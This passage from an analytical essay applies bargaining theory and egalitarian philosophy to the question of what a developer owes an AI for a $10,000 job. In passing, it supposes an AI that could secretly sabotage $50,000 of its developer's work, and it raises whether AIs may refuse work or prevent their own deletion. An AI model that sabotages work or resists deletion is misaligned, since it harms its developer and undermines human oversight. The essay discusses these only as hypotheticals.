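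If K is $100,000, the AI gets about $10.50. That takes it only a tenth of the way to full satisfaction, but a tenth now counts for about $10,000, as much as the developer gains. The more the AI's satisfaction counts, the less money the AI receives. (At K = $10,000 the two best possible gains are equal and the payment is $339, as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.)

The rule can fail more obviously with the satiable AI. At K = $1,000, this AI reaches its full gain once it has $100. The only ways to equalise the gains are to give it another $8,900 that it has no use for, or to destroy the money. A common repair is to maximise the worse-off party's gain first and then, among the agreements that achieve this, maximise the better-off party's gain. Every payment from $100 to $9,000 leaves the worse-off party with a gain of $1,000, and the developer does best at $100, so the AI gets $100. Imai (1983),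 in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, gives an axiomatic basis for this order of priority with any number of parties, using fractions of each party's best possible gain instead of gains at a fixed rate.

The tie-breaking repair doesn't help with the nearly satiable AI, because another dollar always raises its utility a little. There are no ties to break, so strict priority for the worse-off still gives it $9,000. Two AIs that would behave almost identically in nearly any realistic choice are therefore treated very differently, with one paid ninety times as much as the other. This difference counts heavily against absolute priority for the worse-off when preferences are nearly satiable, unless the exchange rate is high enough to prevent such cases.

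### The largest total

The *utilitarian* rule picks the agreement with the largest sum of utilities. Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that, under certain assumptions, society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, so this rule also needs an exchange rate.

In the running example the sum keeps rising as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar's worth of satisfaction to the AI, which means as long as K × 0.01 × e^(−0.01w) is more than 1. So the payment is

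w = 100 × ln(K/100)

for any K above $100, and zero for any lower K.

| K: what the AI's full satisfaction counts for | Payment under equal gains | Payment under the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about $9,000 | $230 |
| $10,000 | $339 | $461 |
| $100,000 | about $10.50 | $691 |

The two rules move in opposite directions because maximizing the sum gives the next dollar to whoever would gain more from it, while the egalitarian rule gives it to whoever has gained less so far. The contrast is sharpest when the AI gains a lot from every dollar, however many it already has. If the AI always gains a thousand times as much from a dollar as the developer does, maximizing the sum gives the AI all $10,000, while the egalitarian rule gives it $9.99.

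For cheap goals, the utilitarian rule is practical because it doesn't require a precise exchange rate. If K is wrong by a factor of ten, the nearly satiable AI's payment is wrong by only $230, and the satiable AI gets exactly $100 whenever K is above $100.

The sum doesn't depend on what each party would have without a deal, so threats don't change the payment. If the developer threatens to delete the AI on the terms described earlier, the Kalai–Smorodinsky payment falls from $339 to $286, while the utilitarian payment stays the same. But for the same reason, the rule can set a payment that the developer would refuse. In the earlier case of the free older system, which leaves a surplus of only $100, it would still pay the AI $230 at K = $1,000. Restricting the rule to deals that both sides would accept solves this problem, and the AI then gets the whole $100.

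Nash's rule turns out to be a compromise between these two. In the running example, both give the AI $457, the Nash payment, when K is about $9,640. At any other rate the Nash payment lies between theirs. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out the general result: in two-party problems, the Nash solution gives each party at least the smaller of its egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs, and no other continuous, scale-invariant rule does so. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a similar relation to the egalitarian rule and a rule that equalises losses, measured from each party's best outcome. (Equal losses would give the AI $175 at K = $1,000 and $525 at K = $100,000.)

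This is a reason to use the Nash solution when the parties accept that some exchange rate is correct but can't agree what it is. Neither party could then complain that both of the other rules would have treated it better. The guarantee is quite weak, since at K = $1,000 any payment from $230 to $9,000 would meet it.

### Setting the exchange rate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who use game theory think that any account that favors one representation of people's utilities over others introduces moral judgments. The methods below differ in how explicit those judgments are.

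The simplest way to compare satisfaction is to scale each party's utility so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The *relative utilitarian* solution maximizes the sum of these scaled utilities. Pivato (2007) defends it in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, partly on axioms of fairness and consistency. Scaling within this one deal makes K $10,000, so the AI gets $461, only $4 more than under the Nash solution.

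However, the worst and best outcomes of a single deal are an odd basis for comparing two parties. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) call a scaling *narrow* if it is set separately for each decision and *broad* if it is set across all the decisions that might come up. A narrow scaling can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even when one party has much more at stake.

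A broad scaling avoids these problems but greatly changes the result for an AI whose goals cost little to satisfy. Suppose the developer's total gains or losses across all its dealings could vary by $1 million, while a few hundred dollars would take the AI through most of its range of satisfaction. Fully satisfying the AI would then count as much as a $1 million gain for the developer. The AI would receive $921 under the rule that maximizes the sum of satisfaction and about $1 under the egalitarian rule.

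MacAskill and his co-authors reject 0-to-1 scaling because it favours preferences that sort nearly everything into two levels. Their example uses moral theories, which raise the same mathematical problem as people. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and hardly anything else matters. When both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, a single lie counts as badly as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. An AI that cared only whether someone had pressed a red button would have a similar advantage. Every decision about the button would put its entire range at stake, but only a small part of the range of a party with more varied concerns.

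They propose giving each party's utilities the same *variance*, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The aim is *equal say*, so that no party has more influence than another merely because of how someone scaled its utilities. A party that is indifferent between all the options has no say, so one can measure a party's say by how far its utility function is from complete indifference. With the ordinary definition of distance, this equals the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). They also draw on voting theory to argue that a tiny increase in a party's weight should improve the expected result, as judged by that party, by the same amount whichever party receives it. Equal variance is the only scaling that achieves this.

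Neither argument is conclusive. The first argument leads back to 0-to-1 scaling if distance means the largest single difference rather than ordinary distance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with the three on the problem, reports that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

Equal variance also requires deciding which options to count and how heavily. In the running example, this decision matters more than anything else. If every payment from $0 to $10,000 counts equally, K is about $41,000, and the AI receives $602 under the sum and $28 under equal gains. If only payments up to $1,000 count, on the grounds that nobody would seriously propose more, K falls to about $1,440, and the AI receives $267 under the sum and about $8,560 under equal gains. The parties' preferences are the same in both cases. MacAskill and his co-authors would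 weight the options by a fixed prior probability, which doesn't change with new evidence. They acknowledge that different parties will have different priors, but reply that any method of combining people's preferences has to settle on one set of probabilities.

### Objections to equal say

Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to scalings that rely only on the structure of preferences. First, they ignore the complexity of a mind. A digital thermostat has a simple preference about temperature, and giving it an equal say could make that preference count as much as all of a person's preferences. Second, they leave out the emotional side of wanting something, which people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is. Third, they give a powerful agent with good alternatives the same weight as a weak agent without them, so the powerful agent may see no reason to accept the result.

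Part of the reply to the first two is that equal say need not rest on a claim about how strong anyone's desires are. MacAskill and his co-authors distinguish that claim from two others. One is that fairness requires equal scales even if some parties want things more, since otherwise a being with enormously strong preferences could dominate every decision. The other is that equal scales are a reasonable basis for agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Neither depends on emotional intensity. They don't resolve the thermostat case, however, because somebody still has to decide on other grounds which systems get a say at all.

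This decision is more pressing because digital minds could reproduce quickly and cheaply, as Shulman and Bostrom stress. If ten copies of the AI in this example did the same $10,000 of work together and each counted as a separate party, they would receive $2,303 in total under the utilitarian rule at K = $1,000, instead of $230.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a different response to their first two objections, which is to investigate what psychological features make one desire stronger than another and weight preferences accordingly. Coakley's view in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good* (2015) would support this approach. On that view, comparing what is good for different people is possible, but we lack the knowledge to do it. The approach is plausible for humans because they have similar nervous systems and show distress in similar ways. But an AI's expressions of desire may have little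 to do with anything like a feeling, and it is unclear what inside the system would count as evidence of one. If the investigation found no feelings, K might be zero, or feelings might have been the wrong thing to look for.

To answer the objection about power, Shulman and Bostrom consider setting the weights by actual or hypothetical bargaining. A powerful party would then have a reason to accept the result, and beings that benefit enormously from resources could not dominate beyond their bargaining power. But they warn that this comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable, however little bargaining power the vulnerable have. Such weights may also be unnecessary in a two-party deal. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both measure gains from the disagreement point, which already reflects how good the developer's alternative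 is. Giving the developer extra weight for that alternative would count the same advantage twice.

Past deals don't help much in finding the rate either. In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) suppose that an observer sees how parties divided various sums of money but doesn't know their utility functions. If every party gets the same fixed amount when there is no deal, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian theories fit exactly the same records. Each predicts only that everyone receives more when there is more to divide, and that nobody gets nothing while someone else gets something. A developer could pay AIs for years without an observer being able to tell from the payments which rule it was following, let alone what K was.

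What each party would pay for a thing is a common scale that people can observe fairly directly. Rachmilevitch describes this as the usual interpretation when theorists treat utilities as comparable. It works well for a painting or a piece of land, but it settles very little when the parties are dividing money, because a dollar is worth a dollar to each of them. Every division then has the same total, and equal gains are $5,000 each.

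## Why fairness might be judged by resources

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules all depend on the parties' utility functions. A resource rule counts what each party receives, without using utility functions. The simplest is the *equal split*, which gives each party half of the resources in the surplus, or $5,000 in the running example. Another pays the AI a fixed fraction f of V, the value its work produced for the developer. If f is 10%, the AI gets $1,000.

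An accountant could apply either rule without knowing what the AI wants. But someone first has to decide how much value the AI produced and what unit to measure it in, and neither decision is easy.

### How much the AI contributed

V is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, but it is unclear which alternative to use. In the earlier case, an older system could do $9,900 worth of the same job for free. If the alternative is that nobody does the job, the AI produced $10,000, and a tenth of that is $1,000. If the alternative is that the older system does it, the AI produced $100, and a tenth of that is $10. The developer would refuse to pay $1,000, because it would keep only $9,000 and could have $9,900 without a deal. But paying $10 cuts the AI's pay by 99% because of a system that did none of the work.

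The equal split has the same problem, because the surplus is measured against having no deal. In this case the equal split gives the AI $50, compared with $44 under Nash's rule, so counting resources barely helps an AI whose developer has a good alternative. Counting resources does help against threats that have nothing to do with money, such as the developer's threat to delete the AI, which lowered the Nash payment by $69 but left the equal split at $5,000.

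One could also compare the AI's work with the worst it could have done. Suppose it could have ruined $50,000 worth of the developer's other work without getting caught. V is then $60,000 and the AI gets $6,000, so an AI that could do more damage would earn more.

The baseline is even harder to set when AIs work in teams. If two AIs each do an essential half of the job, removing either one loses the whole $10,000, so V is $10,000 for both. If f is one half, each AI would get $5,000, leaving the developer nothing. If either AI could have done the job alone, removing one changes nothing, so V is zero for both.

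The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that avoids these extremes. Each party gets the average of what it would add by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. For one AI and one developer, this gives the equal split. If the developer uses ten copies of the AI, the copies together get $9,091 if each does an essential part of the job, but $909 if any one of them could do the whole job. The developer decides how to divide the job, so it could choose between those figures. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying each copy separately, but only because nobody knows how much the copies would care about one another's pay. This reason concerns motivation and doesn't settle how many shares ten copies deserve.

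Costs also have to be subtracted before the money is divided. If the job uses $2,000 of electricity and hardware, the surplus is $8,000 and the AI gets $4,000. The developer may also want to deduct part of the cost of training the AI. Bargaining theory's definition of surplus doesn't allow this, because the developer has already spent that money and won't get it back by refusing the deal. The developer could reasonably reply that without the training there would have been no AI to share with.

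### Dollars, compute or a share of the future

Money is the obvious unit for measuring resources. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs in money or compute, because both are useful for a wide variety of goals. But an equal split in one isn't always an equal split in the other. Suppose a developer has $10,000 to share with an AI, and customers pay $4 for an hour of computing that costs the developer $2 to supply. If the developer gives the AI 1,250 hours, the AI receives $5,000 worth at the customers' price, but the developer still has $7,500. To make the two amounts equal, the developer would have to give the AI about 1,667 hours, worth $6,667 at the customers' price.

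The gap between a fixed sum and a fixed share grows with time. Suppose the $5,000 sits in escrow for decades, keeping pace with prices, while the world's wealth grows a hundredfold. It could still buy as much as before, but its share of the world's wealth would have fallen by 99%. An AI that wants to run one particular simulation wouldn't mind, but one that wants influence over the future would rather have a fixed share of future resources. A resource rule is appealing because it doesn't require knowing what the AI wants, but choosing between a sum and a share is hard without that knowledge.

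### When every dollar counts the same

There is one case in which the choice of measure makes no difference. Suppose that the AI, like the developer, values every dollar as much as the one before. Nash's rule then splits the money equally, however steeply either party's utility rises. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each party's fraction of its best possible gain is now just its fraction of the money. If the surplus is S and the AI's payment is x, the rule requires

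x/S = (S − x)/S,

which gives x = S/2. So Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the equal split all pay the AI $5,000. (The egalitarian and utilitarian rules can still differ, since they depend on the exchange rate.)

Anyone who uses Nash's rule therefore already accepts an equal split between parties who value money linearly. The disagreement begins when one party values money nonlinearly. Suppose two AIs do identical $10,000 jobs for the same developer, in separate deals. One values every dollar equally and gets $5,000. The other is the AI of the running example and gets $457. The $4,543 difference comes entirely from the second AI's attitude to money.

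A defender of the resource measure thinks being content with less is the wrong kind of reason for paying someone less. If a monk and a gambler did the same job, and their employer paid the monk a tenth as much because he was content with it, many people would say the employer was taking advantage of the monk.

### Plain tastes and expensive ones

Rawls discusses tastes of this kind in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982). He measures people's shares by *primary goods*, things that citizens need whatever they want out of life: basic liberties, a free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that people with equal incomes are not equally satisfied. In Rawls's version of the objection, one person is satisfied with a diet of milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive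 wines and exotic dishes.

Rawls replies that people help form their own preferences. Those with plain tastes have presumably adjusted what they like to the income they could expect. It would be unfair to give them less now to spare others the results of their own lack of foresight or self-discipline. Saying that the wine drinker can't be held responsible for expensive tastes would mean treating people as passive carriers of their desires.

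Rawls wrote this to explain why expensive tastes don't entitle anyone to more, but the unfairness he describes falls on the person with cheap tastes, who in the running example is the AI. The developer values each dollar of the $10,000 as much as the one before, so a rule that satisfies both equally has to give the developer nearly everything. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the developer gets $9,661 and the AI gets $339, which is roughly how the wine drinker and the bean eater would fare.

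The comparison isn't exact, because Rawls's reply depends on a capacity to form and revise one's own ends, which he attributes to citizens who cooperate over a whole life. An AI may have had no part in forming its preferences, since its developer trained it, so it can't claim credit for having moderated its desires. But the developer can't easily claim the benefit of the AI's contentment either, because the developer isn't a victim of its own tastes. A company's utility is linear in money because it can always spend or distribute another dollar, and nobody is distraught when it has to share.

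Rawls uses primary goods only to judge the basic institutions of a society, and he leaves open whether they suit other comparisons. For example, people give birthday presents that they know will please, and doctors look at what their patients need. So his essay doesn't directly settle what one AI should earn for one job. It is more relevant to whether AIs in general may own property or refuse work, if they are the sort of beings to whom justice applies at all.

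Another of his arguments applies better to AIs. People can check publicly who has which rights and how much income, without examining anyone's state of mind, whereas citizens with conflicting aims will never agree on how to compare their happiness. The contrast is even greater with an AI, because an auditor could confirm that it had received $5,000, but nobody could confirm that it was 99% satisfied. So even someone who thinks satisfaction is what ultimately matters has a reason to use the resource measure in practice.

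Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) contrasts the two measures more directly. *Equality of welfare* means transferring resources among people until no further transfer would make them more equal in welfare. *Equality of resources* means transferring them until people's shares of the total are as equal as possible. In Dworkin's example, a wealthy man is drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants to go into politics, and another is a poet with humble needs. If he aims at equal welfare, the poet gets the least, and the playboy may get as much as the blind child.

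Dworkin's main example is an imaginary playboy called Louis, who lives in a society with equal welfare and deliberately develops a taste for rare wine and plovers' eggs. Louis is now less satisfied than everyone else, so equality of welfare would make the others pay for his new taste. Most people find this unacceptable. Dworkin argues that they can't explain why without the idea that Louis already had a fair share, which he was free to spend on a more expensive life, but that he wasn't free to take from other people's shares. This fair share can't be defined by equal welfare, because equal welfare would give Louis more.

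If a person's fair share shouldn't grow when they become harder to please, it shouldn't shrink because they are easy to please. Dworkin's example is Jude, who wants very little and so has much less money than other people under equality of welfare. Then he reads Hemingway and longs to watch bullfights in Spain. The trip would cost more than he has, but even if he got the money, he would still have less than anyone else. It seems harsh to refuse him because he has cultivated an expensive taste. Dworkin would have given him an equal share from the beginning.

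An AI could be in Jude's position. Suppose a developer pays it $457 because it wants so little, and a year later it becomes interested in a project that costs $3,000. If it had received $5,000, it could have paid for the project itself. This is a practical reason to pay an AI more than it can currently use, though this reason applies only if the AI's preferences might change.

### Luck, choice and Tiny Tim

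Roemer (2002) describes Dworkin's view as a division between a person's preferences and a person's resources, where resources include endowments that the person had no role in choosing. Two philosophers responded to Dworkin in 1989, and both thought he had drawn the line in the wrong place. One of them, Cohen (1989), argued in *On the currency of egalitarian justice* that Dworkin's own motivation, to compensate people for bad luck and hold them responsible for their choices, supports a different division, because unchosen preferences are also a matter of luck.

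In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Photography costs more, so Paul gets less out of the same income. Paul could take up fishing, but he hates it and can't help that, so Cohen thinks he has a claim to some help. By the same reasoning, someone lucky enough to be easily pleased may have a claim to less. Cohen would give Jude enough money to watch his bullfights, but he sees nothing unreasonable in Jude getting less than other people, since Jude is lucky to get so much out of it.

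Arneson (1989), in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, reached a similar position starting from welfare. He thinks resource standards fail because people differ in their ability to turn goods into a satisfying life, for example because of a disability. Adding talents to the list of resources doesn't help. If everyone had an equal claim to a surgeon's talent, the surgeon would have to pay the others for every hour she spent in her garden instead of operating. Philosophers call this the slavery of the talented, and it would be a serious problem for a very able AI that wanted some time to itself.

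But Arneson also rejects equal welfare, because it doesn't account for voluntary risks, negligence or the deliberate cultivation of expensive tastes. He wants people to have equal *opportunity* for welfare. Roughly, if each person's possible life choices were drawn as a branching tree, everyone's best path should offer the same expected welfare as everyone else's best path, and likewise for second-best paths, and so on. What people then do with their options is up to them. A monk who trained himself over many years to be content would keep his full share, because he started with the same options as everyone else. A person who was born placid would need less money to have the same options. Most AIs with goals that take few resources to satisfy would resemble the placid person more than the monk.

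So Cohen and Arneson offer the best philosophical support for paying such an AI less, but that support has two weak points. First, it requires the AI's utility numbers to measure something like welfare, when they represent its choices between gambles. Second, the money taken from Jude goes to people who would otherwise be worse off than he is, whereas the money withheld from the AI goes to its developer. At an equal split, the developer gets 50% of the most it could have gained and the AI gets nearly 100%, but only someone who treats those percentages as comparable would conclude that the developer needs help.

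Contentment also doesn't always justify giving someone less. Cohen's example is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tim is very cheerful, perhaps the most cheerful person in the story, so someone who looked only at opportunities for welfare would have no reason to buy him a wheelchair. Cohen thinks egalitarians would offer him one anyway, without first asking how happy he was, because being unable to walk is a disadvantage in itself.

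Cohen also thinks fairness depends on more than resources. He describes a man who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. The man lacks no ability, and the reason to buy him expensive medicine is that it would prevent the pain. Cohen concludes that people should have equal access to *advantage*, which includes welfare and things like the ability to walk.

An AI that is 99% satisfied with $457 might still be unable to refuse work, own anything or prevent its own deletion. If these inabilities are disadvantages like Tim's disability, the AI has a claim to have them addressed even though it is satisfied. But Tim needs a wheelchair, and a cash payment equal to Scrooge's income would be a strange substitute. His case better supports giving an AI particular protections than giving it another $4,543.

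### Why a big gain doesn't rule out exploitation

A developer accused of exploiting its AI might reply that under Nash's rule the AI comes closer to its maximum utility than the developer does.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer showed why this defence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives his argument with two examples. In one, a surgeon overcharges a patient for a life-saving operation. In the other, a shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. Each deal leaves both sides better off than no deal. The patient gains far more utility than the surgeon, and the shovel's buyer may well gain more than the shop. Yet if anyone has been exploited, it is the patient and the buyer. The exploiter has power because it stands to gain little and can easily walk away.

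The AI is in the same position under Nash's rule. It gets only $457 because it gains so much utility from the first few hundred dollars that it is unwilling to risk losing the deal. Its 99% reflects weak bargaining power as much as good treatment, so a large gain in utility can't show that the AI was treated fairly.

It doesn't follow that the AI was exploited. The patient wanted the money that the surgeon took and could have used it for many other things. The shovel's buyer is $15 worse off paying $30 than paying $15. But the nearly satiable AI hardly cares about the $4,543 between its payment and an equal split, and the satiable AI doesn't care at all whether it gets $100 or $5,000. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called a wrong that is bad for nobody a *free-floating evil*. According to the encyclopedia entry, overcharging for a shovel isn't one, since the buyer would have done better at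 the normal price. Underpaying the satiable AI may be one, at least if satisfying the AI's preferences is the only thing that can be good for it.

If comparing gains won't identify exploitation, we need another way to set the fair price. Wertheimer suggested the price that the goods would fetch in a competitive market where everyone was well informed. This gives a sensible answer for the shovel, because its normal price was $15 the week before. For the AI, it could give almost any answer. If thousands of identical AIs competed for one job, and each would accept a cent, the wage would be about a cent. If many developers competed for one irreplaceable AI, the wage would be close to $10,000. Copying an AI costs little, so the first market is more realistic, and by its standard $457 is extremely generous. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports Ruth Sample's objection that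 Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair one. Her objection seems especially strong in the AI's case.

Some philosophers think that even paying the AI a cent would be hard to condemn. According to what they call the *non-worseness claim*, a deal that benefits both sides, has everyone's consent and harms no outsider can't be worse than no deal, provided that each side had a right to walk away. On this view, if the developer may leave the AI with nothing, giving it a cent can't be worse. According to the encyclopedia, one can also reverse the argument and conclude that leaving someone with nothing is worse than people had thought. The developer's right to walk away is also much less obvious than a shopkeeper's, because the developer created the AI and gave it the wants that a payment would satisfy, whereas a shopkeeper didn't create the people who need shovels.

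### What bargaining theory leaves out

Roemer published two results in 1986 that seem to support opposite conclusions about which measure to use. One is that bargaining theory includes too little information about resources to be a theory of justice. The other is that equality of resources implies equality of welfare.

The first is that Nash's graph, which plots the possible agreements as pairs of utilities, doesn't record what the parties are dividing. Suppose two people share a fund of $10,000, and get nothing if they can't agree. One simply wants money. The other is dying, and w dollars' worth of a drug would give them a 1 − e^(−0.01w) chance of survival. If the patient cares only about survival, the graph is identical to the one for the AI and its developer. Under Nash's rule, $457 therefore goes to the drug, which leaves the patient with about a 1 in 96 chance of dying. Another $543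 would cut that to about 1 in 22,000. Most people would think it right to give the patient the extra money and wrong to give it to an AI that wanted more paperclips, but no rule that uses only the graph can treat the two cases differently.

Roemer concludes that principles of justice must take account of what he calls the "names" of goods. Scanlon, a philosopher sympathetic to the resource measure, agrees in his reply, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), and adds that defenders of equal resources would have agreed from the start.

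They would not welcome the other result. Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, lists conditions that a rule for equalising resources might have to meet, and proves that only one rule meets them all, the one that equalises utilities. He had already argued in *Equality of Talent* (1985) that this is the only coherent way to understand equal resources. The main conditions are these:

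- *Domain.* The rule applies to every economy that one can describe by amounts of goods and utility functions, without saying what the goods are.
- *Pareto optimality.* This is Nash's condition, applied to divisions of goods.
- *Symmetry.* Parties with the same utility function get equal shares.
- *Resource monotonicity.* When there is more to divide, no party's utility falls.
- *Consistency.* Suppose that the rule has already handed out some of the goods, and that the remaining goods now affect everyone's utility exactly as the goods in some smaller economy do. Then the rule divides the remaining goods as it would divide the goods in the smaller economy.

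Roemer motivates the consistency condition with an example in which Andrea and Bob share some corn. Bob gets less satisfaction from his corn because he has lower levels of certain endorphins, chemicals that affect how good things feel. Someone who cares only about equal resources might at first ignore Bob's lower satisfaction. But endorphins are a resource too, and Bob has fewer, so he seems to deserve more corn.

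The proof generalises this thought by redescribing any two parties with different utility functions as having the same underlying utility function but different amounts of some hidden good, as with the endorphins. The parties are alike in the redescribed economy, so symmetry requires equal shares and hence equal utilities. The other conditions then extend this result to the original economy. In the running example, the egalitarian rule would replace the equal split of $5,000, and the AI's payment would again depend on the exchange rate between its satisfaction and the developer's.

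Scanlon thinks that a defender of resources should reject most of these conditions. The domain condition removes the names of the goods, and without names, bundles can be compared in size only by the utility they produce. Pareto optimality and monotonicity also rely on utility. Scanlon offers replacements based on bundle size. Under these, a rule shouldn't pick a division if another would give somebody a larger bundle and nobody a smaller one, and nobody's bundle should shrink when there is more to divide.

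The equal split meets both of these replacement conditions, but it doesn't meet Roemer's version of Pareto optimality when the AI is satiable, because moving $4,900 from the AI to the developer would help the developer without taking away anything the AI values. This counts against either the equal split or Roemer's condition, depending on which measure one already accepts.

Scanlon objects most to the consistency condition, because it applies to far more cases than Andrea and Bob's. The extra goods in the larger economy could be hidden causes of people's preferences, but they could also be cheese, for people who enjoy crackers only with cheese, or goods unrelated to the others. The condition requires the same division in all these cases if the utilities match. The natural reason to accept this is that utility sums up everything that matters to justice, which people who judge fairness by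 resources deny.

But the story leaves defenders of resources to explain why endorphins shouldn't count as resources if money and compute do.

Scanlon answers that people can defend a list by pointing to general interests they share, such as food, shelter and education, even when their preferences differ. He compares this with religion, where people of different faiths can agree that being free to worship is important, and a fair society protects that freedom for all of them. It doesn't compensate someone whose religion is full of guilt. She would find an offer of compensation odd, because she thinks she has good reasons for her beliefs and doesn't regard them as bad luck.

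The most plausible shared interest among AIs is in money and compute, since these help with almost any goal. An AI that wants knowledge and an AI that wants paperclips could both accept them as a fair measure of what they had received. An AI that only wants someone to press a red button once does not share this interest, and a list of resources drawn up for it might contain only the button.

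## When one party has no use for an equal share

The most obvious objection to judging fairness by resources is waste. The satiable AI needs only 1% of the $10,000, so it has no use for the other 49% it would get in an equal split.

The parties can avoid the waste without going back to the utility measure if they start with equal claims and each can release any part of its claim it doesn't want. This requires knowing the most the AI wants, but not how strongly it wants it or how its satisfaction compares with the developer's.

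### Releasing what a party doesn't want

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, examined a rule of this kind. The example there is a group of people who run a business together and have to share out a fixed amount of work. Each has a favourite share, called a *peak*, and likes a share less the further it is from the peak in either direction. If the peaks add up to more than there is to divide, the *uniform rule* gives each party

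min(peak, λ),

where λ is a cap, the same for everyone, that makes the shares add up to the total. If the AI's peak is 1% and the humans' peak is 100%, the cap is 99%, so the AI gets 1% and the humans get 99%. If a second AI wanted 60%, the cap would fall to 49.5%, and both the second AI and the humans would get that much.

(When the peaks add up to less than the total, the rule uses a common floor instead of a cap, and some people get more work than they want. This matters less for money, which a party can usually decline.)

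*Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson, 2014) describes the same division as a gradual process. Someone hands out the resource in small, equal portions. The AI stops receiving portions once it has its 1%, and the rest goes to the humans.

Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, ignores who the parties are, and prevents any party from gaining by misreporting its preferences. The equal split has the last two properties but is inefficient. Dividing in proportion to the peaks would give the AI 0.99%, and the AI could get more by exaggerating its needs. If the parties took turns taking what they wanted and the humans went first, the AI would get nothing.

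The uniform rule should also appeal to people who want equal resources, because it has the smallest gap between the largest and smallest shares of any efficient division. Thomson mentions the criticism that it fully satisfies some parties at the expense of others. If the AI wanted $4,000, it would get the full amount, while the developer would get $6,000 of the $10,000 it wanted. That looks lopsided on the utility measure, but the developer has little to complain about on the resource measure, since it gets more than half the money.

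If a satiable AI's utility rises linearly up to its peak, Nash's rule gives the same payments as the uniform rule. The payments differ when utility is curved, because the uniform rule depends only on the peaks.

### Wants and claims

*Constrained equal awards*, a rule for dividing too little money among creditors, uses the same formula. Everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. If there is $10,000 to divide, and the AI claims $100 and the developer claims $10,000, the AI gets $100 and the developer gets $9,900. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, attributes the rule to the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides.

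In 1985, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed a different rule for two claimants, called *concede-and-divide*. Each party first concedes whatever it doesn't claim, and they then split the rest equally. The AI concedes $9,900 and the developer concedes nothing. That leaves $100 in dispute, so the AI gets $50.

| Rule | AI claims $100 | AI claims $4,000 | AI claims $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
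| Constrained equal awards | $100 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| In proportion to claims | $99 | $2,857 | $4,444 |
| Concede-and-divide | $50 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The AI does worse in the last two rows because those rules treat the developer's wish to keep all the money as a claim to all of it. That would make sense if each party had a signed contract for the amount it claimed. But the developer claims $10,000 only because it could use $10,000, and wanting more is a poor reason for getting more, as Dworkin's discussion of expensive tastes suggests. If the developer claimed $1 million, the proportional rule would give the AI only about $1 of the $100 it claimed. Constrained equal awards would still pay the AI the full $100, so it is the better rule for parties who start as equals.

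### Who envies whom

In 1967, the economist Duncan Foley proposed testing a division by whether any party would rather have another party's share than its own. If none would, the division is *envy-free*. Envy here refers only to preferences, so an AI can envy a developer without feeling anything. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, calls this the first fairness criterion for concrete division problems that depends only on how each party ranks the options. It therefore needs no interpersonal comparison.

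In 1974, Hal Varian defined a fair division as one that is efficient as well as envy-free. Dworkin used the envy test to explain what equality of resources means. In his story, shipwrecked people bid for everything on an island, each with the same number of clamshells. When the auction ends, nobody prefers another person's purchases, because they could have made those purchases themselves.

When the satiable AI gets 1% and the developer gets 99%, the AI doesn't envy the developer, because the extra 98 percentage points would be useless to it. The developer doesn't envy the AI either. Any payment to the AI from $100 to $5,000 is envy-free, but only $100 is also efficient.

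The nearly satiable AI always prefers more money to less. When there is only one divisible good, it envies the developer whenever its own share is smaller, so only the equal split passes the test. The payment rises from $100 to $5,000 because of a preference so slight that it would almost never affect what the AI did.

A similar jump, from $100 to $9,000, counted heavily against giving strict priority to the less satisfied party. A defender of the envy test has a somewhat better reply. If each AI is entitled to half the money, the satiable AI loses nothing by giving up $4,900, but the nearly satiable AI loses something, however little, and it is still entitled to that money even if it would hardly notice the loss.

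This reply assumes that the AI was entitled to half, which the test was partly supposed to establish. It also makes thousands of dollars depend on a preference that nobody could observe in practice.

One could add a tolerance, and ignore any envy so weak that the AI wouldn't accept a 1% risk of getting nothing in order to swap shares. The AI's payment w then has to satisfy

u(w) ≥ 0.99 × u(10,000 − w).

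With a 1% tolerance, this gives the nearly satiable AI at least $461, the satiable AI at least $99, and an AI that values every dollar equally at least $4,975. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1% raises the nearly satiable AI's minimum to $691. With the 1% tolerance, Luce and Raiffa's poor man would get about $49.50 of the $100, compared with $33 under Nash's rule, so having a curved utility function isn't enough to count as easy to satisfy.

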